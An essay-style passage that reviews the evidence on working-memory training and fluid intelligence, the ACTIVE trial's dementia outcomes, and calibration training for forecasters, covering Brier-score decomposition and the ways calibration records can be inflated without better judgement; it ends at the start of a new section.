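Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that working-memory training raised scores on matrix tests, and that more training raised them more. Four groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Each had its own comparison group, which took the tests before and after and did nothing in between. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training explained 7% of the variance in the later intelligence scores, which is very roughly a difference of half an SD between trained and untrained people. That would be a remarkable gain from a few weeks of half-hour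 sessions. Several commercial brain-training programs use the task.

Redick and colleagues looked at the four studies separately and found that their methods and results differed. Some groups had only seven or eight people. The 8-day groups took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, while the others took a different matrix test, the BOMAT. The 12-day and 17-day groups had ten minutes for the BOMAT, and the 19-day groups had twenty. The two longest studies showed a gain from training, and the two shortest did not. This fits the claim that more practice helps more, but the studies differed in more than the amount of practice. A ten-minute limit on a 29-item test also rewards speed, so a person might score higher by hurrying.

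Jaeggi's group ran a larger study in 2010 and gave everyone both Raven's matrices and the BOMAT. On Raven's, the 25 people who trained on the dual n-back improved by 0.98 SD and the 43 untrained people by 0.10. On the BOMAT, the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, a difference that could easily be chance. If training had raised fluid intelligence by nearly a whole SD, the gains on the two tests would probably have been closer, because their puzzles are so similar.

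### Active and passive comparison groups

The untrained people in both studies were a *passive* comparison group. Subtracting their gains doesn't remove the effects of attending twenty sessions, getting used to hard tasks on a screen, or believing that one's mind is getting sharper. An *active* comparison group spends the same time on another demanding task that should not affect the target ability. Researchers choose the task partly to match the two groups' expectations, since people who expect to do better may do better for that reason alone. This is an *expectation effect*, like the placebo effect in medicine. Unlike patients given a dummy pill that looks like the real one, trainees can always see what they are practising, so researchers can at best find a comparison task that seems equally likely to work.

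Redick and colleagues gave their comparison group a visual search task. People had to spot a letter F among Es and Ts and say which way it faced, with more letters on the screen as they improved. Earlier research with over 500 people had found no link between this skill and working memory. Twenty-nine people practised visual search for twenty sessions, 24 practised the dual n-back, and 20 did no training. Everyone took 17 tests before, halfway through and after the training period, including eight of fluid intelligence and three of multitasking. The researchers did not tell anyone to expect an improvement.

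Both trained groups got better at their own task, but no group improved significantly more than another on any of the 17 tests. Training did not produce even near transfer to the two other working-memory tasks. The study was large enough to detect a medium effect almost certainly, but it could have missed a small one. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because the researchers first tried to match people on their early multitasking scores and then had to replace dropouts. Three of the reasoning tests were too easy to leave much room for improvement, but removing them did not change the result.

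The trainees' reports were much more favourable. Ten of the 23 people in the n-back group said the study had changed how they carried out daily activities, compared with five of 49 in the other two groups. One wrote, "My ability to multitask has improved", but the multitasking tests showed no sign of this. A trainer who had relied on a questionnaire would have concluded that the course worked.

Other trials with both kinds of comparison group had the same result. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compared twenty sessions of dual n-back with twenty sessions of tracking moving objects and with no training. Both trained groups were still better at the tasks they had practiced six months later, but neither improved on anything else. Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017), in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, found no benefit from six weeks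 of online training either.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, which helps when each study is small. An early one by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme, which Redick and colleagues cite, found that working-memory training raised scores on nonverbal ability tests by 0.19 SD on average. But the effect was 0.38 SD in the twelve comparisons with untreated control groups and zero in the ten with treated control groups.

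A later meta-analysis of dual n-back studies in adults under 50 found a small but significant gain in fluid intelligence. *Comparison of Cognitive Change after Working Memory Training and Logic and Planning* describes other researchers' reanalyses of the same data. One team accounted for people's starting scores and found smaller effects. A second used Bayesian methods and found support for a gain over passive control groups but not over active ones.

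A training effect can also appear because the comparison group got worse. Suppose both groups solve an average of 12 puzzles at first, with an SD of 3. Afterwards the trained group still averages 12 and the comparison group averages 10.5. Subtracting one change from the other gives an effect of 0.5 SD, though the trained group's score did not change. The benefit could be real if the second version of the test was harder. Or the comparison group, having done nothing for a month, may have been bored at the second sitting. Redick re-examined five studies with positive results and attributed significant gains in fluid intelligence to falling scores in the comparison groups.

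Measuring near transfer requires deciding which tests count as near. *Can we enhance working memory?* notes that several meta-analyses included untrained variants of the training task among their memory tests, which inflated the apparent improvement. Someone who has practised n-back with letters will probably do well at n-back with digits, but this is weak evidence of better working memory in general.

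The newest meta-analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem. It pooled 55 studies with 3,492 healthy participants and examined transfer between two kinds of memory task. *Updating* tasks, such as n-back, require people to keep replacing what they hold in mind. *Span* tasks require them to remember a list and then recall or recognise it. The table compares its results with the earlier ones.

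| Source | Type of training | What people were tested on | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melby-Lervåg and Hulme | Working memory, all kinds | Verbal working memory | 0.79 |
| Melby-Lervåg and Hulme | Working memory, all kinds | Spatial working memory | 0.52 |
| Melby-Lervåg and Hulme | Working memory, all kinds | Nonverbal ability, against untreated groups | 0.38 |
| Melby-Lervåg and Hulme | Working memory, all kinds | Nonverbal ability, against treated groups | 0.00 |
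| Fu and colleagues | Updating | Span tasks | 0.18 |
| Fu and colleagues | Span | Updating tasks | 0.05 |
| Fu and colleagues | Updating | Abilities other than working memory | 0.12 |
| Fu and colleagues | Span | Abilities other than working memory | 0.01 |

The 0.12 is the recent estimate most favorable to far transfer. It is statistically significant, and the intelligence measures alone showed a similar pattern. If all of it reflected intelligence, it would equal nearly two points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. But studies needed only a control group, not an active one, to be included, so some or all of it could come from expectation or effort. *Cognitive Training* combined 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 people and several kinds of training, including chess, music and video games. Near transfer remained after correction for placebo effects, but far transfer fell to zero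 after correction for both placebo effects and publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones.

### Changing what people expect

If expectation explains the gap between active and passive groups, changing people's expectations should change their scores. Jarrett's *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?* (2016) describes how Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues tested this in 2016 with two recruitment flyers. One advertised brain training and mentioned cognitive enhancement, while the other only asked for participants. Fifty people signed up, took intelligence tests, practised the dual n-back for one hour, and took more tests the next day. An hour is too short to plausibly affect intelligence, yet the people who had answered the suggestive flyer improved, while the others did not. The improvement was equivalent to 5 to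 10 IQ points, according to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *placebo effects in brain training* (2016).

Both groups did equally well on the n-back, so the first group probably wasn't just more able. But people chose which flyer to answer, and those who answered the suggestive one believed more strongly that intelligence can grow. The flyer may have raised their expectations, or it may have attracted people who would have tried harder on the second test anyway. Either effect would distort a study that recruited its trainees with such a flyer and its comparison group without one. But Foroughi said in George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects* that the findings "do not invalidate previous work".

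The result has not held up well. Waltrip (2020), in *Open-Label Placebo Cognitive Training May Be Ineffective for Cognitive Improvement*, recruited students online with similar flyers and analysed 168 of them. This time the people who had answered the brain-training flyer did worse, with scores falling by 3.3 puzzles between the two tests, against 2.0 for the others. The drop in both groups suggests that the students were tired or bored, and all of them had watched a video about placebo effects, so this was not a clean replication. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, recruited everyone openly for memory training and compared people who thought intelligence could grow with people who thought it was fixed. The two groups did not differ after an hour of training.

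The best evidence comes from *Expectation effects in working memory training* (Parong, Seitz and colleagues, 2022), an experiment that Jaeggi co-authored. Participants did either n-back training or a trivia game over multiple sessions. The researchers told half of each group to expect improvement and the other half to expect the opposite, and reinforced this with test sessions altered to make people feel they were getting better or worse. People with positive expectations later did better on two matrix tests, an n-back test and a task-switching test. N-back training itself had a significant effect on the n-back test and a paper-folding puzzle, but not on either matrix test. The overall effect of expectation was only just significant, and had faded by a later test, after the researchers had explained the deception.

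Expectation can raise matrix scores, though apparently not every time and not for long. It probably doesn't explain all of the gains. If expecting to improve were enough, the people who practised visual search in Redick's study should have done better than those who did nothing, and they didn't, although the neutral instructions may have kept their expectations low. An active comparison group is still useful because it controls for whatever effects the two kinds of training share, even if we don't know how much of that is expectation.

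### Gains on one test or on many

A person's score on a matrix test depends partly on a general ability to reason and partly on things that matter only for matrix tests. Psychologists separate the two by giving people many different tests and looking at what the scores share. They call the shared part a *latent factor*, meaning a quantity that nobody measures directly but that would explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. For test *j*, the simplest version is

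$$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j F + e_j$$

Here x is the test score and F is the general ability. The loading λ is how strongly the score depends on that ability, τ is the expected score for someone of average ability, and e is everything else that affects the score.

If training raises general ability, each test score should rise in proportion to the test's loading on the general factor. In Redick's study, the two Raven's tests had loadings of 0.71 and 0.67, while two tests of quick comparison had loadings of 0.21 and 0.16. A 0.5 SD gain in general ability should therefore raise the Raven's scores by about 0.35 SD and the speed scores by about 0.1 SD, with the other tests in between. A large rise on one matrix test and none on the other reasoning tests would point to a change specific to that test, which in the formula is a rise in its τ with no change in F.

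*Measurement invariance* is the condition that a test relates to the ability in the same way in every group and on every occasion. Two people with equal ability should then have the same expected score, whether or not one of them has trained. If someone moves a bathroom scale from a tiled floor to a thick carpet halfway through a diet, the change in the reading combines lost weight with the effect of the carpet. Similarly, if training teaches people a trick for matrix puzzles, the change in their scores combines any gain in ability with the effect of the trick. Researchers test for invariance by checking whether a model still fits the data when τ and λ are held equal across both groups and before and after training. This usually takes hundreds of people and several tests of each ability, so most training studies have been too small for it. Redick and colleagues did a simpler version, averaging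 each person's gains over all the tests of one ability, and again found no benefit from training.

Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, trained people on complex span tasks, which interrupt memorising with another small task. The trainees improved on similar tasks with different materials, but not on measures of fluid intelligence. Such a result is easy to misread if the only memory test closely resembles the training.

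Using many tests is not enough to show that a gain is real. Jaeggi's 2010 study used two tests of fluid intelligence, but both were matrix tests, so a trick for one would probably work on the other. Parong's experiment raised scores on four rather different tests by changing expectations. A gain across different kinds of tests is good evidence against a test-specific trick, but extra effort could still explain it, so a study also needs an active comparison group.

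### How people solve the puzzles

There are two common ways to solve a matrix puzzle. One is to work out from the grid what the missing piece must look like, then find it among the options. The other is to rule out the options one at a time, which tends to work less well on hard items. A score doesn't show which method someone used, but their eye movements do to some extent, because people who rule out options keep looking back and forth between the options and the grid.

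In *Do we really become smarter when our fluid-intelligence test scores improve?* (2015), Taylor Hayes, Alexander Petrov and Per Sederberg recorded the eye movements of 35 people who took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices twice. Changes between sessions in the order in which people looked at the parts of the puzzle accounted for about a third of the variance in score gains. Once the researchers had removed that part statistically, the remaining gain was no longer significant. Many people seem to have scored higher because they had found a better way to solve the puzzles.

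With only 35 people, a remaining gain that isn't statistically significant could still be real. These people also retook the test without training their memory, and a comparison group would show the same retest gain. Strategy could therefore explain a benefit of n-back training only if the training helped people find better strategies than they would by just retaking the test. Hayes and colleagues think this is possible, since people could pick up useful habits during training without noticing and apply them at the final test.

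A better strategy would count as better reasoning if it helped with unfamiliar problems in general, and it should then also raise scores on tests without grids. Some of the strategies Redick's trainees reported plainly wouldn't do that. The trainee who reached n = 10, while another never got past 4, reported grouping the items in threes and picturing each letter inside its square. These are sensible ways to play n-back but offer little help with an analogy or a number series.

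### Replies from the defenders

One reply is that training works only for people who get better at the training task. In a 2011 study of children, Jaeggi and colleagues split the n-back group by how much each child had improved, and concluded that the amount of improvement determined whether intelligence scores rose. This is reasonable, since training that teaches nothing can hardly transfer, but the children were not randomly assigned to improve a lot or a little. Those who improve a lot at a dull computer task may be more persistent or in better spirits than the rest, which could also raise their scores on the final test.

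Parong and colleagues found that training raised scores on an untrained n-back test, and that people with higher n-back scores also had higher matrix scores. They conclude that far transfer happens through near transfer. This kind of analysis multiplies the effect of training on n-back scores by the relationship between n-back and matrix scores. Training certainly raises n-back scores, and the two scores are correlated even in people who have never trained, so the product can be well above zero even if training improved nobody's reasoning. The analysis would be more persuasive alongside a clear effect of training on matrix scores.

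Redick and colleagues also included a passive group, in case the active group's comparison task trained something useful and so hid a real benefit of n-back training. The n-back trainees did no better than the passive group either. A small benefit for some people remains possible, but it would be much smaller than the gains reported in 2008, and there is currently no good reason to practise n-back in the hope of reasoning better.

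### Dementia diagnoses twenty years later

People might want more from mental training than higher scores on reasoning tests. The largest trial in older adults, Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly (ACTIVE), recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. The comparison group was passive, and the other participants had up to ten sessions of one kind of training. Memory training taught tricks for remembering, reasoning training taught people to solve problems with a serial pattern, and speed training gave them less and less time to find things on a screen. *Alzheimer’s disease prevention* reports that each kind mainly helped the ability people had practised. In the speed and reasoning groups, that benefit was still there ten years later.

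Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, linked 2,021 of the participants to insurance claims up to 2019. In the comparison group, 48.7% had been diagnosed with dementia. None of the three kinds of training significantly lowered the rate overall. But people who had speed training and then booster sessions about one and three years after the original course had a rate of new diagnoses about a quarter lower than the comparison group's (hazard ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.59 to 0.95). People who had speed training without boosters were diagnosed at about the same rate as the comparison group (hazard ratio 1.01).

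Only people who had finished at least eight of the ten sessions could get boosters, and they may be healthier than average, so comparing them with the whole comparison group is a little unfair. Coe and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, because the trial had chosen at random which eligible people got boosters. Within the speed group, people assigned to boosters had a ratio of 0.81 relative to eligible people who were not, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.0, at the edge of significance. The plan they registered in advance left out the boosters. They call this an oversight, since boosters had been part of the trial from the start. With three kinds of training, each with and without boosters, one favourable result could also be luck. An earlier ten-year analysis, which *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* cites, had found a ratio of 0.71 for speed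 training, but its interval reached 0.998 and it followed the same people.

Expectation is less obviously a problem here than with matrix tests. People who expect to improve may try harder on a test a week later, but it is not clear how that would delay a doctor's diagnosis for years. The memory and reasoning groups also had trainers, sessions and reasons to expect improvement, and booster sessions made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

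Training can therefore have a real-world benefit without producing broad gains on reasoning tests, and speed training may be an example. It might preserve a narrow skill that matters in old age, or affect the ageing brain in some way that puzzles don't measure. Training can also produce lasting gains on practised problems without a clear real-world benefit. Ten years later, the reasoning group was still better at the kind of problem it had practised, but over twenty years its members were not significantly less likely to be diagnosed with dementia.

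## Forecasters scored on calibration

Forecasting tests judgement more directly than a matrix puzzle does, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Many people who want to think better therefore practise calibration. They assign probabilities to many claims, look up the answers, and adjust their confidence. Muehlhauser (2018), in *New web app for calibration training*, announced a free program for this from the funder Open Philanthropy, and consultants sell courses in it. The target is good judgement under uncertainty, and the proxy is the calibration record.

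A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing what will happen on a particular day. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Forecaster A knows this average and says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 80% on 30 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. She says 8.6% on the other 70 days, and it rains on 6. Both are perfectly calibrated, since 24 is 80% of 30 and 6 is 8.6% of 70, but only B's forecasts help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

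### The Brier score and its three parts

Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that does tell the two apart. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, take the difference between each day's forecast *f* and the outcome *x*, square it, and average over all N days:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - x_t)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecaster A scores 0.49 on each of the 30 wet days and 0.09 on each of the 70 dry ones, for an average of 0.210. Forecaster B scores about 0.103.

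Grouping the days by forecast shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a forecaster says $f_k$ on $n_k$ days, and it rains on a share $o_k$ of them. Her average loss on those days is

$$o_k(1-f_k)^2 + (1-o_k)f_k^2 = (f_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

The first term on the right is calibration error. The second is the loss that remains even when the forecast matches the group's rate of rain, and it shrinks as that rate approaches 0 or 1. Averaged over all the groups, it equals the same expression for the whole period, $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, minus the spread of the groups' rates around the overall rate $\bar{o}$. So the Brier score has three parts:

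$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Resolution measures discrimination. For B it is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.3)², or about 0.107. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. A third forecaster, C, has the same information as B but says 100% whenever B says 80% and 0% whenever B says 8.6%.

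| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| B | 0 | 0.107 | 0.210 | 0.103 |
| C | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.210 | 0.120 |

Although C is badly overconfident, it is far more useful than A, but a trainer who scored only calibration would rank A higher. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns of the same problem in tests of AI forecasters.

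### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *p* and announces *f*. By the same algebra, her expected Brier penalty is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when she announces exactly what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is *strictly proper*. BSPS's *Accuracy and Calibration* gives the example of a forecaster who is 70% sure. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she announces 70%, 0.25 if she announces 90% and 0.30 if she announces 100%.

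If the penalty were the absolute error instead of the squared error, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%. Practice would then teach her to exaggerate her confidence.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who wants a low score on a given question does best by reporting the probability she believes. The rule doesn't by itself make her beliefs more accurate. The incentive also changes if only the winner of a contest gets a prize, because a middling forecaster will probably lose if she reports honestly but might get lucky if she exaggerates.

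Scoring calibration alone does not reward honesty even in the simple case. Suppose a forecaster has said 80% ten times and been right only six times. She can make her record look calibrated by saying 80% about ten things she is certain of, which brings her to 16 right out of 20. The Brier score penalises this because each of those ten answers receives a penalty of 0.04, while an honest 100% would receive none.

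### Passing a calibration test on any sequence

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass a calibration test on any sequence of outcomes. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) notes that this holds even for a completely uninformed forecaster. She must see each outcome before making the next forecast and choose her forecasts partly at random. For any margin of error, some forecasting rule of this kind will almost surely bring her calibration within that margin in the long run, even if an opponent who knows the rule chooses the outcomes.

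If the forecaster used no randomness, her opponent would win. As *U-Calibration* (2023) explains, he could work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. He can't do this if she draws her forecast at random after he has fixed the weather.

A later proof by Foster uses a rule that chooses between two neighbouring forecasts. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) calls this rule almost deterministic. Suppose the forecaster gives the chance of rain as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a tally of wet days for each forecast. She has said 40% on 100 days, and 46 were wet, which is 6 too many. She has said 50% on another 100 days, and 47 were wet, which is 3 too few. If one of her tallies is exactly right, she uses that forecast. Otherwise, there must be a neighbouring pair like this, because the 0% tally can't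 have too few wet days and the 100% tally can't have too many.

Today she says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would make the 40% tally worse and the 50% tally better, and a dry day would do the opposite. She chose these probabilities so that 6 × 1/3 equals 3 × 2/3. The expected change in her total imbalance (the sum of the squared errors in the tallies) is then small and almost the same whether it rains or not, so the opponent's choice hardly matters. Using steps finer than 10% makes the remaining error smaller. She does this by keeping track of her past errors, without learning anything about rain.

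Some later theorists made the test harder. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who checks only the days after a wet day will find that it never rained on them. A rule for selecting which days to check is called a *checking rule*. *Predictions as statements and decisions* similarly requires calibration among days with the same circumstances as well as the same forecast. These stricter tests are of limited help, because universal randomised methods can pass many of them with no prior knowledge, as *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes. Another test, *smooth calibration*, weighs nearby forecasts together instead of treating 40% and 41% as unrelated, and a forecaster can pass it without using randomness.

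Foster and Sergiu Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) draws the more useful conclusion that experts should be judged by the Brier score, since anyone can remove calibration error. They look for expertise in how well a forecaster sorts the days into groups. They also give a method for correcting another forecaster's calibration as the forecasts arrive, while keeping the benefit of her sorting. In the rain example, this method would bring C's forecasts close to B's.

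Calibration still has some value to people who use forecasts. If the calibration error is zero, the Brier score can't be worse than the uncertainty term, so someone who takes the forecasts at face value does at least as well as someone who always assumes the average. Forecaster A's forecasts are exactly as good as assuming the average.

### Improving the record without better judgement

People don't need Foster and Vohra's theorem to improve a calibration record, because simpler methods work. A proper score catches some of them.

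| What the forecaster does | Does the Brier score catch it? |
|---|---|
| Gives the base rate (the overall average) every time | Yes, because resolution is zero |
| Understates certainties to balance earlier mistakes | Yes, because each understatement costs points |
| Chooses easy questions | No |
| Splits one question into many | No |
| Waits until the answer is nearly clear | No, if scoring starts with her first forecast |

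Someone who gives a 99% probability to each of a hundred statements like "the sun will rise tomorrow" gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and is almost perfectly calibrated. Every forecast is honest, and the score is proper for each question she answers, but it doesn't measure whether she avoided hard questions.

Splitting one question into many can also improve a forecaster's score without adding knowledge. In an election with ten candidates, a person who has never heard of any of them can turn "Who will win?" into ten yes-or-no questions and answer 10% to each. Exactly one candidate wins, so her calibration is perfect, and her Brier score of 0.09 is better than the 0.103 of forecaster B, who knows something about rain. Splitting can also count one lucky guess many times. A person who correctly guesses that a share price will soar can collect twenty successes by forecasting that it will pass each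 of twenty thresholds.

Comparing the Brier score with the uncertainty term exposes the election trick, because both are 0.09 and the forecaster has not improved on the uncertainty term. But even this comparison fails if she mixes 50 obvious truths with 50 obvious falsehoods. Uncertainty is then at its maximum, because half the statements are true, and her resolution looks excellent. The sound remedy is to have everyone answer the same questions at the same time. Volunteers rarely tolerate this for long, so forecasting tournaments usually let them choose and then try to correct for their choices.

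### The first training experiments

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements, each followed by detailed feedback. Their judgements improved a great deal, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions had much the same result. Only 24 people received training across the two experiments.

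Such a sudden improvement looks more like a single correction, such as saying 65% instead of 80%, than a skill that grows with practice. The correction makes people's numbers more useful without necessarily improving their discrimination. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) went further, suggesting that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They had found that someone who learns every earlier outcome before making the next judgement should always expect to be calibrated anyway.

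### The Good Judgment Project's hour of training

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast political and economic events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran a randomised experiment on training with them. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report the results from all four years in *Developing expert political judgment*.

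Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and could change their forecasts until the question closed. The researchers randomly chose which volunteers received training. The training took at most about an hour and covered base rates, averaging several estimates, updating on new evidence, common biases, and the difference between calibration and resolution. In the first year, a second version that taught people to think through scenarios worked about equally well.

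The table gives the average Brier scores of people who worked alone, with the probability training for the first year. The project summed the squared errors for every possible answer, so its scores on a yes-or-no question are twice those in the rain example, and always saying 50% would score 0.50.

| Tournament year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
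| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gains are between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations of forecasters' scores, which is large for an hour's work. They also appeared on questions about real events that nobody could have rehearsed, so they are much harder to dismiss than gains on a familiar test.

Trained forecasters were ahead at both the start and the end of each nine-month tournament, so the benefit lasted at least that long. Nobody knows how much longer, because people who returned for another year stayed in the same group while the training kept changing. Practice probably doesn't explain the advantage, since untrained people who returned for the second year scored no better than untrained newcomers, and in the third year they did slightly worse.

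Question selection is a more serious concern. Chang and colleagues standardised scores within each question, which removed any advantage from choosing questions that everyone found easy, but a forecaster could still gain by choosing questions she knew more about than others did. The third year's training recommended this under the heading "Select the right questions to answer", while the fourth year's training instead advised forecasters to decide how much effort each question deserved. But the gains were larger in the first two years, before the course included any such advice, so this kind of selection probably isn't the main explanation.

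The analysis also left out anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer in the year. If the training discouraged some of the less committed volunteers, their absence would make the trained group look better. Adjusting for cognitive ability did not remove the benefit of training, but commitment is harder to measure.

Some of the improvement may have come from diligence. Trained people revised their forecasts more often than untrained people (1.58 forecasts per question against 1.35 in the first year), and statistical analyses in two of the four years suggested that this explained part of their advantage. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better scores. Someone using a comparison class might ask how often leaders in similar trouble have lost office within a year.

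This is a better use of the base rate than in the rain example, where everybody knows it and falling back on it is a way to avoid forecasting. For a question about a coup, finding a sensible comparison class takes judgement, and many people never look for one. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and questions with an obvious comparison class may favour the people who use one.

### Calibration or discrimination?

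The training warned people about overconfidence and gave them a short test with feedback on it. Moore and colleagues (2017) found that the training halved overconfidence over the following year. But the project's forecasters were only slightly overconfident overall. Over three years and nearly half a million forecasts, their average confidence in the outcome they thought most likely was 65.4%, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

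A correction that small can't explain the gain in Brier score. On the scale of the rain example, training improved the average score by about 0.02. If untrained people had been overconfident by five percentage points on every question, removing that overconfidence would have improved their score by only 0.05², or 0.0025. Individual errors may be larger than the average, since one person's overconfidence cancels another's underconfidence, but something besides average confidence must have improved. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found in the first two years of data that training improved both calibration and resolution.

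Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, looked for the source of the improvement. Their model of a forecast has three components. *Bias* is a consistent tendency to overestimate or underestimate the probability of change. *Information* is the part of a forecaster's judgement that varies with what happens, and *noise* is the part that varies for unrelated reasons. They compared trained and untrained individuals on 191 questions, using the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question closed.

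| Component | Untrained | Trained | Resulting improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.8% |
| Information | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.0% |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.70 | 6.2% |

Training helped almost entirely by reducing noise, so forecasts varied less for irrelevant reasons. The trained forecasters knew no more about the world than the others. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training made forecasters better at turning a vague hunch such as "very likely" into a probability.

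Lower noise can look like mere caution, because noise pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%. But caution alone does not fit these figures. In the model, the correlation between a forecaster's judgement and the outcome is the information divided by the square root of information plus noise:

$$\frac{0.34}{\sqrt{0.34+0.91}} \approx 0.30 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.34}{\sqrt{0.34+0.70}} \approx 0.33$$

This correlation rose slightly, so discrimination across the whole group improved. The correlation would have stayed the same if trained people had only pulled every judgement towards the middle by the same proportion. Part of the improvement may have come from trained people using the probability scale in more similar ways. That would help anyone who compares or averages their forecasts, even if no individual became better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

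A more recent analysis of the tournament data, *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025), casts some doubt on the gain. The ordinary Brier average starts only when a person makes her first forecast, and events usually become easier to predict as they approach, so people can score better by waiting. The researchers tried scores that account for timing, most of which weight later errors more heavily or fill in the missing early days. With these scores, the benefit of training was no longer significant.

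Trained people were also more accurate when Satopää and colleagues compared everyone at 30 days before closing, and when Chang and colleagues compared the groups day by day. This suggests that their advantage didn't come from joining questions later, but neither comparison fully rules this out because both exclude people who had not yet made a forecast. Schuler and colleagues set a very strict threshold for significance because they tested 29 variables, and a small real benefit could easily have missed it. The improvement in accuracy is well supported, but it is less clear that training helped people predict further ahead.

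### Commercial courses and apps

Shorter and cheaper training has produced weaker evidence. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours, with no comparison group. The analysts answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. They also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

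Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false questions. Afterward, they were less confident on both. Their calibration on the ranges improved by about one standard deviation, but they became more underconfident about the true-or-false questions. Improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other, and Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence without making people better at monitoring it.

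Averaging the two tasks would have hidden this, because overconfidence on one cancelled underconfidence on the other. Overall bias fell from 0.21 to 0.01, which looks like near-perfect calibration. The results from the ranges alone would have made the course look very successful.

The course also told people to start with extremely wide ranges, and a proxy based on ranges is particularly easy to satisfy. Someone who knows nothing about city populations can answer "between 1 person and 10 billion people" for nine cities and "between 1 and 2 people" for the tenth, and be right exactly 90% of the time.

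Feedback after every question may not improve calibration. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, in which participants judged which of two cities was larger. Some participants learned only whether they were right. Others also saw a score based on their confidence and, after each block of questions, how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration compared with a control group.

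*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports more success with 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the harder version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. The study was exploratory and relied on statistical matching to make the groups comparable, so it needs repeating. But it tested people on real events over a whole season, which is much closer to what a trainee would want than another quiz.

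Lower confidence can be valuable when it changes what people do. Sieck and Arkes asked people to judge from five facts whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and let them consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. Most people rarely looked at it, although they did worse than the equation and were highly overconfident. Ordinary calibration feedback made no difference in two experiments. In a third, more intensive feedback reduced participants' overconfidence; they then relied on the equation more, and their judgements improved.

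## Paying people for accurate confidence in the laboratory

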